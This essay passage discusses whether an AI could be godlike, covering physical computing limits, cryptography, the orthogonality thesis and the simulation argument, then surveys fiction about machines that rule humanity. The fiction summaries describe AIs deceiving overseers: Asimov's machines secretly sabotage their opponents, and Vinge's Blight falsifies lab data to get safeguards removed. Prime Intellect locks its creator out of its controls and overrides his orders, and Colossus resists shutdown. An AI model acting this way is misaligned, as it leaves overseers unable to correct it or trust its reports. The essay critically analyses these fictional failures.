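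The limit still leaves enormous room for improvement. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* generously estimates that human-made computers had performed a total of about 2 × 10^31 operations by about 2001. A one-kilogram computer running at the limit could repeat them all in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second.

Lloyd then applied the same rule to all the matter whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. He concluded that it could have performed about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits. He rounded freely, and a more careful calculation could change the exponent by one or two. Even a machine that had turned the whole visible universe into a computer at the Big Bang could not have done more than this by now.

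The speed of light limits how close a machine could come to being present everywhere. A message to the far side of the Earth and its reply would take at least 0.13 seconds. A person would hardly notice the delay, but a processor running at three billion cycles a second would go through 400 million cycles while it waited. A planet-wide machine could seem to people to be everywhere at once while its parts did most of their work separately. If the machine spanned the Galaxy, a reply from the far side would take about 200,000 years, too long for its parts to seem like one mind present everywhere.

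Tevfik Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, compares God's omnipresence to an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that people could reach from anywhere through the internet. By his figures, about 66 per cent of the world's population was online in January 2024, so such a machine would have been out of reach for about a third of humanity.

### Secrets a machine could not guess

A machine could have all the relevant facts and still not know what follows from them. Wolpert gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. Only one pair of primes gives that product, but the person may have no way of finding that pair. Much of modern cryptography relies on problems of this kind.

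Suppose a message is encrypted with a 512-bit key, a string of 512 zeros and ones. There are 2^512, or about 10^154, possible keys. Even if a computer could test a key in a single operation, testing all of them would take about 10^34 times as many operations as Lloyd allows for the whole history of the universe.

A quantum computer using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996 could find the key in about 10^77 steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. The universe could perform that many steps, but Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need nearly seven billion billion years.

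Some secrets are safe from any amount of computing. In a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long and never uses the key again. Every message of that length then fits the coded text equally well, so a machine that tried every key would produce every possible message and have no way to choose between them. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. But a machine could still get the message by bribing the sender or reading it over his shoulder.

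### An assumed limit that fell

Most codes in use are not one-time pads, and their safety depends on the assumption that nobody will find a much faster way to break them than trying the keys. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, was a similar assumption.

The hypothesis was about 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle has n variables, which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. If they are right, better methods might reduce the number of steps, but it would still grow exponentially with n.

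OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time is, apart from constants and smaller factors,

2^(n log log n/√(log n))

The number that multiplies n in this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, which saves nothing, and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables. Anthropic says the model behind its own refutation found the core idea in 14 million tokens of output, roughly as much text as a hundred novels.

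The day after OpenAI's announcement, Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* how large a puzzle must be before the company's method does anything except try every choice. For the fastest version, the answer is about 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe has room for only about 10^90 bits, so nobody could write the puzzle down. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles.

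The refutation therefore gives a machine no new practical power. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method doesn't help find the shortest route through a list of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. But the refutation does show that experts can rely on a wrong assumption for 27 years. They had used it to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work, though their conclusions may still be true.

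The most important limit that experts still assume is that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible group. If P = NP, and the method were fast enough to use, a machine could find most encryption keys about as easily as check them, and nearly all codes except one-time pads would fail.

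Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. Fortnow admits that less than five years earlier he failed to foresee that AI would be finding proofs, so his timetable is weak evidence. His belief that P ≠ NP has better support, because a fast method for all NP problems would be a far greater surprise than a slightly faster one for 3-SAT. But decades of failed searches for faster methods once supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis too.

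### Whether intelligence would make a machine good

Physics doesn't prevent a machine from being perfectly good, since even a weak and ignorant creature might be. People disagree about whether great intelligence would make it good. Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that it would not. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

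The thesis builds on the Scottish philosopher David Hume's view that people use reason to work out how to get what they want, but that reasoning alone cannot make them want anything. Suppose, for example, that a machine has a detailed model of the world and a planner that searches the model for ways to reach a goal. If an engineer replaces the goal of curing diseases with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, the planner will work just as well as before.

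The word "almost" allows for a few odd cases, such as a machine whose final goal was to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Developers train today's models on human writing and human judgements, which may make decent goals much more likely than the goal of making paper clips.

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes, can reply as follows:

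1. There are moral facts.
2. A mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them, as it would discover new theorems.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would have some motive to act well.

The third step is the weakest, and not all realists accept it. Some people seem to know that cruelty is wrong but not care. A defender of the argument has to say that these people don't fully understand that it's wrong, which is hard to test. Even if the step is true, "some motive" might be too weak to outweigh a strong desire for paper clips.

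The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave realists a better example. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself, even if the man made no mistakes in planning. If some goals are irrational, perhaps a perfectly rational mind could not have them. But Bostrom can accept this, because his thesis is about skill at planning. The man could still be a brilliant engineer, and a machine with an irrational goal could still outwit everyone who tried to stop it. To defeat the thesis, a realist would have to show that no mind can plan extremely well without caring about moral facts, and nobody has shown this.

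### Simulated worlds and their creators

A machine inside the universe could not have created it, but it could create a simulated world and be a creator to anyone who lived there. Bostrom's paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) argues that we might already be in that position ourselves. Suppose that a fraction p of civilisations like ours survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and that each of these runs N simulations on average. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of all such people who are simulated is

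f = pN/(pN + 1)

If only one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, but each one that does runs a million simulations, pN is 1,000 and f is 99.9 per cent. The fraction is small only if p or N is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true, though he doesn't claim to know which: almost all civilisations like ours die out too early, almost none of the survivors run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

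Bostrom estimated that simulating all the mental activity in human history would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do that in far less than a trillionth of a second. By Lloyd's figures, an exact simulation of the whole universe would need at least 10^90 bits and 10^120 operations. A simulator with less computing power would have to leave out most of the detail. Bostrom suggests it could fill in the microscopic world only where somebody was looking.

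Bostrom noted that the people running a simulation would resemble gods to its inhabitants. They would have made the world, could watch everything in it, and could break its physical laws. But they might themselves be simulated by someone more powerful who could switch them off, which would make them like Zeus rather than the God of classical theism.

Even complete control of a world doesn't bring complete knowledge of its future. In the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules. A programmer can see every cell and change any of them. But a large enough pattern can work as a computer. By Turing's argument, there is therefore no general method for predicting whether a given pattern will die out, and often the programmer can only run the program and wait.

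The argument also assumes that simulated people would be conscious. If Tononi's theory of consciousness is right, people simulated on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. The machine would have just as much power over the simulated world, but that world would contain no conscious beings for whom it could be a god.

### Godlike only by comparison

A machine could therefore be godlike in knowledge and power only compared with humans, and it could seem to be everywhere only within a region about the size of a planet. It would be a godlike creator only to the inhabitants of its simulations. A machine could also far surpass people in knowledge and power and still be morally no better than they are, or much worse.

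Uyar warns that people may treat a very capable machine as if it could not be wrong. He says nobody checks a pocket calculator's answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, even if the calculator cost a dollar and has no maker's name on it. He expects people to extend the same trust to a superintelligence that had ended a pandemic or prevented several wars. They would give it more authority, it would have more successes, and they would trust it further.

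In his example, the machine then names a hundred people who must die the next day for the good of future generations. Its supporters can't follow its reasoning, but they assume it knows something they don't. Uyar calls the result a "technocratic theocracy", in which scientists and engineers stand between the machine and the public much as priests stand between a god and believers.

His paper is speculative and reports no experiments, but people do follow machines too readily. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Many followed its mistaken advice even though instruments they knew to be reliable showed otherwise.

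People can reasonably trust a calculator because anyone can check its answers, and people have done so countless times. If a machine had a record of ending pandemics, that would be a good reason to trust it with the next one, but little reason to let it decide whom to kill, since nobody could check that decision against a known right answer. The orthogonality thesis also implies that a machine could be excellent at medicine without caring about its patients.

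Uyar recommends teaching critical thinking, making AI systems transparent and preventing any company from monopolising them, but doubts these measures would be enough. Publishing a machine's failures along with its successes would also help. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that this might be more progress in his field than in the previous three decades combined, but also reported that the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

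## Fiction about machines that rule, punish or care for humanity

Uyar's trusted machine that orders a hundred deaths has many predecessors in science fiction. Few of them know everything, but nearly all have power that people can no longer refuse. Decades before anyone built an electronic computer, *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) described people who live underground and pray to the system that feeds them. The computer in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that the American programmer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and published online in 2002, has much greater power. It controls matter itself, but has strict rules against harming anyone.

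| Work | Source of the machine's power | What it wants | What limits it | Do people worship it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster, 1909 | People would die without it | Apparently nothing | Wear, and a lack of people who can mend it | Yes |
| Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict", 1950 | It plans the world economy | The good of humanity | A rule against harm | No |
| Frank Herbert, *Destination: Void*, 1966 | A ship, then space itself | Worship | Nothing obvious | It demands this |
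| D. F. Jones, *Colossus*, 1966 | Nuclear missiles | Peace under its own rule | At first, it needs people to build things | Only in a sequel |
| Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", 1967 | Weapons, then the whole planet | Revenge | It cannot raise the dead | No, they hate it |
| *Star Trek*, "The Return of the Archons", 1967 | Control of minds | A calm society | Its founder's instructions | Yes |
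| Iain M. Banks, Culture novels, from 1987 | It runs ships and habitats | Contented citizens and interesting work | The opinion of its equals | No |
| Williams, 1994 | Control of matter | To satisfy its rules | The same rules | They mostly give it orders |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, 2025 | Computer networks, then nuclear missiles | To outlive humanity | One surviving copy of its source code | A doomsday cult does |

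### How people lose control

Forster's Machine shows no sign of having a mind. It runs the underground rooms where people spend their lives, and buttons in each room supply food, baths and music and show the faces of friends. Vashti, a lecturer, keeps its book of instructions beside her bed and kisses it three times, glancing round as if someone might be watching. Her son Kuno reminds her that men made the Machine. But by then nobody alive understands all of it, and workers know less about their neighbours' parts the better they know their own.

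The Machine breaks down slowly. Gasping sighs appear in the music and the bath water begins to stink, and people complain, then get used to it. They panic only when their beds stop arriving, and calm down when a committee admits that the repair equipment needs repair. A famous lecturer tells his audience to manage without beds for now, because the Machine would wish it. Their dependence on the Machine for air is enough to explain their obedience without threats, and most of them die when it stops.

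Asimov's machines also rule by being useful. In "The Evitable Conflict", four of them calculate what each region of the world should produce. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small errors, such as a steel company making twenty thousand tons too much and a canal in Mexico running two months late. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, concludes that the errors are deliberate. Each one reduces the influence of someone who opposes the machines, and they accept this small harm to prevent a much greater one. Disobeying the machines doesn't weaken their control, because they treat every act of disobedience as data and allow for it in the next calculation.

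Byerley calls this horrible and Calvin calls it wonderful. Robert Geraci (2007), in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, thinks both are right, because the machines make people happy but also reduce them to instruments. But Calvin has very little evidence. A secret kindness would look the same as an ordinary mistake, and the machines won't explain themselves because the truth might hurt people's feelings.

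In *Colossus*, the American government deliberately gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain, so that no panicking general or foreign spy can interfere. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and insists on talking to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The sealed mountain was meant to make the system safe, but it also prevents the builders from switching the computer off.

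The Entity, the AI in *The Final Reckoning*, gains control of missiles by breaking into one country's systems after another. Its followers have taken jobs throughout governments and armed forces, where they act like spies for it.

### What the machines want

Ellison's computer, AM, is the only one in the table that hurts people for its own satisfaction. It began as three military computers built for a world war. One of them became self-aware, absorbed the others and killed everyone except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. AM does this because it blames its builders for making it intelligent but designing it only for war, which left it able to think endlessly and do almost nothing else.

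AM once appears to its prisoners as a burning bush, as God appeared to Moses. It can reshape their bodies and keep them alive indefinitely, but it can't bring back the dead. Two of the prisoners see death as a way out and kill the others. AM then turns the survivor, Ted, into a soft creature that has no mouth and cannot harm itself. AM is plainly a god to Ted by the standard of unanswerable power, but it is so angry because it is still trapped inside its own machinery.

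The crew of Herbert's ship are clones who must build a conscious computer or die in space, because the living human brains that steered the ship have failed. Planners on the Moon arranged the emergency to make them try. The crew's chaplain has secret orders to destroy the ship if the new mind turns out to be dangerous. When the computer wakes, it brings them at once to a planet they can live on and tells them to decide how they will worship it.

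The novel ends there and doesn't explain why a being that can cross space in an instant would care about worship. The ship may need praise, unlike the God of classical theism, or it may ask for worship to benefit the crew or to test them.

In "The Return of the Archons", a leader named Landru programmed a computer 6,000 years before the story begins to preserve a peaceful society after his death. The computer absorbs people into "the Body", where they are placid and obedient except during a scheduled night of rioting. They revere the computer under Landru's name. Captain Kirk of the starship *Enterprise* argues that people without freedom or creativity are not thriving, so the computer is harming the Body. The computer accepts this and destroys itself.

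Banks imagined machines that people might choose to live with. His Minds run giant ships and artificial worlds whose citizens live without money, are hardly ever ill, survive for several centuries and can leave if they want. A Mind can read a person's thoughts, but other Minds find this so disgusting that in *Excession* (1996) they shun the one ship known for doing it and call it by an obscene name.

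That kind of restraint works only when there are many Minds of roughly equal power, because a single machine would have no equals whose opinion it might care about. If all the Minds came to approve of reading thoughts, the citizens could do nothing to stop them.

### Prime Intellect

Williams took his machine's rules from Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in full in 1942:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
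2. It must obey humans, except where this would conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, except where this would conflict with the other two.

A programmer called Lawrence builds these laws into a computer, Prime Intellect, and keeps its source code secret so that no army can remove them. The laws seem to work. After a man fires a rifle in a television studio, the machine refuses to appear on screen beside Lawrence again, even if he orders it to, because the laws put his safety first. Lawrence could probably delete the link it has made between television and snipers, but he is too proud of the refusal to do so.

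The company funding Prime Intellect has spent 126 million dollars on it and wants to sell it to the military. When Lawrence won't cooperate, the company decides to dismantle the machine. Prime Intellect looks for another way to be useful. Its chips signal to one another through a fictional quantum effect that works over a few miles at most. Lawrence shows it the test data, and in less than a minute it works out a new physics that lets it move any object anywhere.

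Lawrence is alarmed and tries to add three prohibitions. The machine accepts a rule against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects the third, which would have stopped it from using any technology to change a person's surroundings without permission. By then it has found Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old woman dying of a morphine overdose in a nearby hospital, and the First Law requires it to intervene.

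The rest of the story follows from this rescue. Prime Intellect restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule and then takes out her tumours. It can't both keep her alive and study what else is wrong, so it copies its circuits into a block of silicon and makes itself about ten times as powerful. It then reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that she is old, as everyone else will eventually be, so it must do something about ageing in general. It also replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, which disarms the world's nuclear weapons.

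In the end it rebuilds reality so that nobody can stay dead, an event people call the Change. Williams picks up the story nearly six centuries later, when Lawrence explains to Caroline how the machine decides what to do. For each law it calculates

action potential = harm from acting / harm from not acting

and it has to act whenever the result is below 1.

Following this formula, the machine has already ended life on about four hundred other worlds because their inhabitants might one day become powerful enough to threaten people. Lawrence calls the threat "a very small risk of a very great harm". But he had defined "human" to exclude aliens, so stopping them counted as almost no harm. This made the top number of the fraction close to zero, and even a one-in-a-billion danger would bring the result below 1.

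Lawrence would like to correct this, but Prime Intellect locked him out of its controls while saving Caroline. He can look at the numbers but not change them. Prime Intellect won't even show him its current program, because doing so has an action potential of 1.065.

The machine is also no longer sure what a human is. Some people have turned themselves into animals, and others have given up bodies altogether. It now regards as human anything that began in a human body and has wishes for the machine to satisfy. Caroline objects that this is circular, since the laws require the machine to serve humans and it recognises humans by the fact that it serves them. The hardest cases are people who asked it to stimulate their neurons one by one until they found the right ones, and who have done nothing since except enjoy themselves. The ban on reading minds doesn't apply, because they choose the neurons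 themselves, and the Second Law requires the machine to help.

Caroline uses these people to argue against the Change. She tells Prime Intellect that anyone who lives forever will sooner or later fall into the same trap, that the people in it are as good as dead, and that the Change will destroy more lives than it saved. The action potential for reversing the Change, which has fallen from 37 to 4.6 over the centuries, drops to 1.12 as she talks. It drops to 1.002 when Lawrence says he agrees, and to 0.999 when he asks the machine to begin stimulating his own pleasure centre.

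Prime Intellect must now undo the Change, but it no longer has the resources and crashes. The two of them wake up on an Earth with no other people.

Caroline's argument is weaker than its effect suggests. Even if each person has some chance of trying the treatment every year, that chance might shrink as people see what happened to those who tried it, and many might never try it. A machine that can rewrite physics should have noticed this. It should also have considered less drastic remedies, such as a time limit on the stimulation, since it had already accepted time limits on another dangerous pastime.

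Kirk's speech to Landru's computer works in much the same way, but Williams explains why an argument could break a machine. If the number is very close to 1, acting may push it back above 1, so the program never settles. In the original design, each processor that took on the problem would fail and another would replace it until none were left. Prime Intellect now consists of billions of copies, and each can restart any copy below it, but no copy is above the top one to restart it.

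Prime Intellect harms people and disobeys Lawrence because it follows its laws. Under the First Law, preventing a murder is no different from preventing old age, and there is no limit on how much of the world a machine may change to prevent either.

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames the machine's design. It has no ethical system beneath the laws, and it serves people's immediate desires without a separate idea of what the service is for. He thinks Lawrence's real failure was building a machine that prevents him from fixing it. This is the more serious fault, because Lawrence could have closed each gap in the definitions as it appeared if he had kept access. Better definitions might have saved the aliens, but somebody would have found another gap.

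Keeping access is hard because a machine with the First Law has a reason to refuse any change that might lead it to protect people less well. Lawrence's last prohibition was such a change. Asimov's Second Law doesn't help, because the First Law overrides it.

### Fear and the promise of salvation

Geraci argues that fictional robots affect people somewhat as God does. He draws on the German theologian Rudolf Otto, who in 1917 used "numinous" to describe the experience of something holy. According to Otto, people dread the holy because it is overwhelmingly powerful and wholly unlike them, but are drawn to it because it offers salvation.

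Anne Foerst, the resident theologian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, suggested in 1998 that people felt both fear and fascination in front of Cog, a real robot with a humanoid head, arms and torso. Mary Gerhart and Allen Russell objected that she had hardly any evidence, and that nobody feels this way about R2-D2, the cheerful robot in *Star Wars*.

Geraci replies that R2-D2 is an exception, and he doesn't claim that all science fiction follows the pattern. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), underground machines keep the rich in comfort, and when one fails and kills its workers, the hero sees it as the god Moloch receiving human sacrifices. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* trilogy, AIs take the names of Vodou spirits and reward the people who serve them. Geraci says the stories differ from Otto's account because their promise of salvation never outweighs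 the threat.

Among the works in the table, Asimov's story and Williams's novel both fit his account well. In Asimov's story, Calvin and Byerley each express one of the two feelings. In Williams's novel, a general whom Prime Intellect has teleported without asking ends up on his knees in tears, while Lawrence sits on a park bench beside the machine's human-looking projection and feeds the pigeons. Forster's believers describe peace, and even ecstasy at pressing a button. They are not much afraid of the Machine itself, but they are terrified when it goes silent.

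Geraci's argument is harder to apply to Ellison and Banks. Ellison's AM offers its prisoners nothing, and their only hope of salvation is death, which it tries to prevent. In Banks's Culture, most citizens enjoy what the Minds provide and feel little dread of them, so the comfort outweighs the threat.

People also often have mixed feelings about things that are not holy. A patient may fear an operation and hope it will save him. Otto separated numinous awe from ordinary fear, and Geraci gives fear of a snarling dog as an example of the ordinary kind. To show that a robot is numinous, Geraci therefore needs characters who find it wholly beyond them, and some of his examples fall short. In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), a bounty hunter desires one android and has to kill another that looks just like her. He is frightened and attracted, but characters in many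 thrillers feel the same way about other people.

Fiction is also indirect evidence for Foerst's claim, which was about people standing in front of Cog. Novels and films can show what writers expect audiences to find believable. Interviews with visitors to the laboratory would have tested the claim better.

### What the plots require

Writers need a conflict that readers can follow and a way to end it, and both needs affect how they portray machines. Malice is convenient because it gives the hero an enemy who can talk. But disaster doesn't require malice, as Forster and Williams show, and a machine with no feelings about people could still starve them by breaking down.

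These stories give the machine a single weak point, which is convenient for the plot. In *The Final Reckoning*, defeating the machine depends on source code from a sunken submarine and on a thief who must pull out one storage drive at the right moment. Landru's computer stands in one room. Williams gives Prime Intellect billions of copies but puts one of them in charge of the rest. AI companies run many identical copies of a model in different data centres, so destroying one machine would achieve very little. People could also stop real models by cutting off their electricity, chips or maintenance, options that Prime Intellect's opponents soon lose.

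In *Technical Background*, Williams says that he doesn't find the way AI develops in the novel very realistic, but that several parts of the plot depend on it. He had to assume that the universe is a big computer, so that a machine could learn to reprogram it. His 1982 outline put a couple of thousand years between the first faster-than-light signals and that discovery, but he cut this drastically when he wrote the book in 1994.

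He also doubts that anyone could install the Three Laws as Lawrence does. He expects the makers of real thinking machines to educate them, somewhat as people bring up children, and to discover what works without understanding it deeply. This was a good guess, since developers shape today's language models mainly by training, and a model contains no number for each law that an engineer could read or edit. He was wrong to expect that developers would release a great deal of simple, less-than-human AI with hardly any attention to ethics simply because they were struggling to get it to work at all. Chatbot companies now put much effort into their models' behaviour, with uneven results.

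The human behaviour in these stories requires less invention. Lawrence knows where the circuit breakers are, and for a while they would probably work, but he leaves them alone because he loves what he has made. The company's president opposes cutting the power because he might lose a very valuable technology. Forster's people never look for a switch. In each case somebody could have acted earlier, but nobody did, in large part because the machine was useful.

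Machines that behave well make it harder for a novelist to find a plot. Life in the middle of Banks's Culture is too comfortable to produce many, so he set much of the series at the edges of its territory, among spies, enemies and people who dislike the Culture. Disasters are far more common in fiction than they would be in a fair sample of possible futures, so the number of fictional machines that turn on humanity doesn't show how likely a real one is to do so.

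## Fiction about minds beyond human understanding

Colossus wants peace under its own rule, and Prime Intellect wants to satisfy three laws. Readers can follow what both machines do because a person can understand their motives. A mind far above the human level might have no such motives, so a novelist has to decide how to portray it.

Vinge met this problem while he was still at school. By his own account, reproduced in Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he planned a story in 1962 about the first man with a direct link between his brain and a computer. His younger sister said it sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee first, in "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). The chimpanzee, Norman, accidentally gains access to every file the United States government holds, about 10^15 bits. He still has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old,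 and he runs away with his favourite books, a typewriter and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts. Readers can follow Norman because the computer raises his intelligence only to about their own level.

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected Vernor Vinge's story with a human hero. The American writer Ted Chiang quotes Campbell's note in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to see a wider problem. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge*, that he liked to write about interstellar empires, but that they now seemed likely to belong to a time after human beings, while he and his readers were still human.

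In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's objection silly. He argues that an author can work out what a higher mind would perceive and do without knowing what it feels like to be one. Dogs can't follow a person reading a book, but they understand a good deal about people. Harris points to Charlie Gordon in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes a brilliant scholar after an operation, and to the people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, who need less sleep and so have more time to learn. These characters are convincing, but they stay at or just above the top of the human range.

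Authors have some advantages over their characters. A novelist can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second. He also decides what is true in the story, so a detective's wild guess can turn out to be right. He can therefore make a character look much quicker than himself, but he can't give the character an idea he couldn't think of himself.

Many writers have avoided the problem by getting rid of the superior mind. Chiang finds this in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally regarded as the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Its hero, a boy with an enormous head, dies before he can do much. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge instead removed nearly everyone else. A few hundred people return to normal time after a device had shut them off from it, and they find the Earth empty. They argue about whether the rest of humanity became something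 greater or somebody killed them. In *Rainbows End* (2006), some characters suspect that a mysterious helper called Rabbit is an AI, and Vinge told the magazine Far Sector that the book gives no definite answer.

### Vinge's zones of thought

Vinge's best-known solution lets humans and gods live in the same galaxy. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can be, and the limit rises with distance from the centre of the Galaxy.

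| Zone | Position | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic centre | Only very simple minds |
| Slow Zone | Farther out, including the Earth | Human minds and ordinary computers, but nothing faster than light and, in practice, no machine as intelligent as a person |
| Beyond | Farther out again, including space well above and below the disc | Travel and messages faster than light, and machines of about human intelligence |
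| Transcend | The outermost stars and the dark beyond them | Superhuman minds, called Powers |

Conditions also change gradually within a zone. At the bottom of the Beyond, a starship covers only about one light year a day. People from near the top wear headbands that link their minds to computers, but the links work poorly farther down. Some goods still work in places where nobody could make them. Factories near the top need almost human intelligence to make antigravity cloth, which traders carry down to customers who don't understand it.

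Pham Nuwen, a spaceman from the Slow Zone, learns about the limits by accident. His expedition looks for advanced civilisations near the galactic centre because the stars are closer together there, but this is the wrong direction. The ships fail one after another, and the last crew members become too stupid to run their life support. Vinge set a later novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), entirely in the Slow Zone, where nobody knows that the zones exist. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* notes that only the reader knows the surviving spacefarers are choosing the wrong direction again at the end of the book.

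A civilisation that reaches the singularity moves to the Transcend and becomes a Power. Powers can send ships and agents down into the Beyond, but no machine can think there as it does in the Transcend. Ravna Bergsndot, who works for a communications company in the Beyond, compares her neighbours to creatures at the bottom of an ocean. The beings on the surface sometimes fish for them or poison the upper water, but cannot easily reach them. She thinks that without the zones, probably no human-level minds would be left.

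The zones remove an objection to most stories about galactic empires, that somebody would have built a superintelligence long ago and it would now run everything. Vinge called the zones a "gimmick" when he spoke to Blaschke, and real physics has no such zones. The light of distant stars shows that atoms there obey the same laws as atoms here. *A Finite Future* (2011) describes the zones as the work of superhuman minds, but Vinge's characters don't know for certain whether anybody made them.

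Ravna has studied "applied theology", a discipline concerned with dealing safely with the Powers rather than with religious doctrine. Its experts work without knowing what a Power thinks. Ravna asks, "How long must a fish study to understand human motivation?" The experts instead sort Powers into types by their past behaviour. They know that few keep communicating for more than five or ten years, so Ravna's company has nicknamed one "Old One" after only eleven years. Perhaps a third of the subject is about how to profit from the Transcend without being destroyed.

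The experts' worst difficulty is testing the instructions that ancient archives contain for building marvellous machines, some of which are traps. The machines won't run in the Beyond, so the instructions can only be tested properly in the Transcend, where the test itself may create a hostile Power. Human researchers from a rich colony called Straumli Realm take the risk. They unpack an archive that has been lost for about five billion years, releasing a Power that others call the Blight.

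Ravna has seen reports of many similar cases and can guess what happened. The first programs were more effective than anything the researchers knew, and they seemed well behaved. Then a more intelligent one got into the laboratory's network and falsified the information there. It made the most cautious staff look incompetent and invented emergencies, so their colleagues built more powerful machines with fewer safeguards. Vinge can describe this part in detail because it contains no superhuman idea, and a dishonest manager could do the same, though more slowly. This makes the passage one of the more useful in the book for anyone who thinks about real AI.

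Vinge found it much harder to describe the Blight from the inside. Vinge (1992) begins the novel with "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." In a working note beside the prologue, he wrote that he didn't want to use the Blight's point of view, and added "too bad!" He conveys its speed by dividing the scene into shorter and shorter times, until ten seconds bring more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation. To describe its feelings, he writes "Try emotions" and lists elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief, so the Blight comes across as a very fast mind with the feelings of a general who has nearly lost a battle.

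The Blight also fails to notice until too late that the humans have loaded a data container onto one of their ships. Vinge explains that an ancient enemy had built blind spots into the Blight. The plot needs some such explanation, because a mind that powerful should have noticed the container in the cargo list, and the story would then have ended in the prologue.

Vinge is careful not to let people outwit the Blight later on. The humans only transport and start a weapon that some greater mind designed. The Blight kills Old One, which leaves part of itself in Pham's brain, and Pham then acts on plans he only partly understands. He sets off the weapon, which the fleeing humans had carried away, and it extends the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years. The Blight stops because its mind can no longer run there, but the change also ends thousands of civilisations and kills trillions of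 people.

### Gods with one intelligible aim

Other writers include a superhuman mind in the story but give it one aim that people can understand. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a family company owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, and the law forbids AIs from making themselves more intelligent. Wintermute wants to merge with Neuromancer. It hires a burned-out hacker called Case and manipulates a small team of criminals, because the merger requires someone to speak a password that Wintermute's designers made it unable to know. Almost the whole book is about the burglary the team carries out for Wintermute.

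Gibson gives the merged mind only a short conversation with Case, in which it appears on a hotel screen with the face of a man Case knows. It says it is now the whole of the world's computer network. When Case asks whether it runs the world and whether it is God, it answers that "things are things", and that it has found another of its own kind in transmissions from the Centauri system. Gibson describes the mind's ambition at length while it is still limited, and stops soon after it gets what it wanted. In the sequels the mind has broken into the pieces that pose as Vodou spirits, which gives Gibson familiar characters to write.

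In *Singularity Sky* (2003), by the British writer Charles Stross, an AI called the Eschaton appears in the middle of the twenty-first century and at once moves most of humanity to planets around other stars. On each planet it leaves a message that says "I am not your God" and explains that it is descended from people and exists in their future. The message gives them a single rule, followed by the words "Or else". They must not violate causality within the Eschaton's historical light cone, which means that nobody may send ships or messages into its past.

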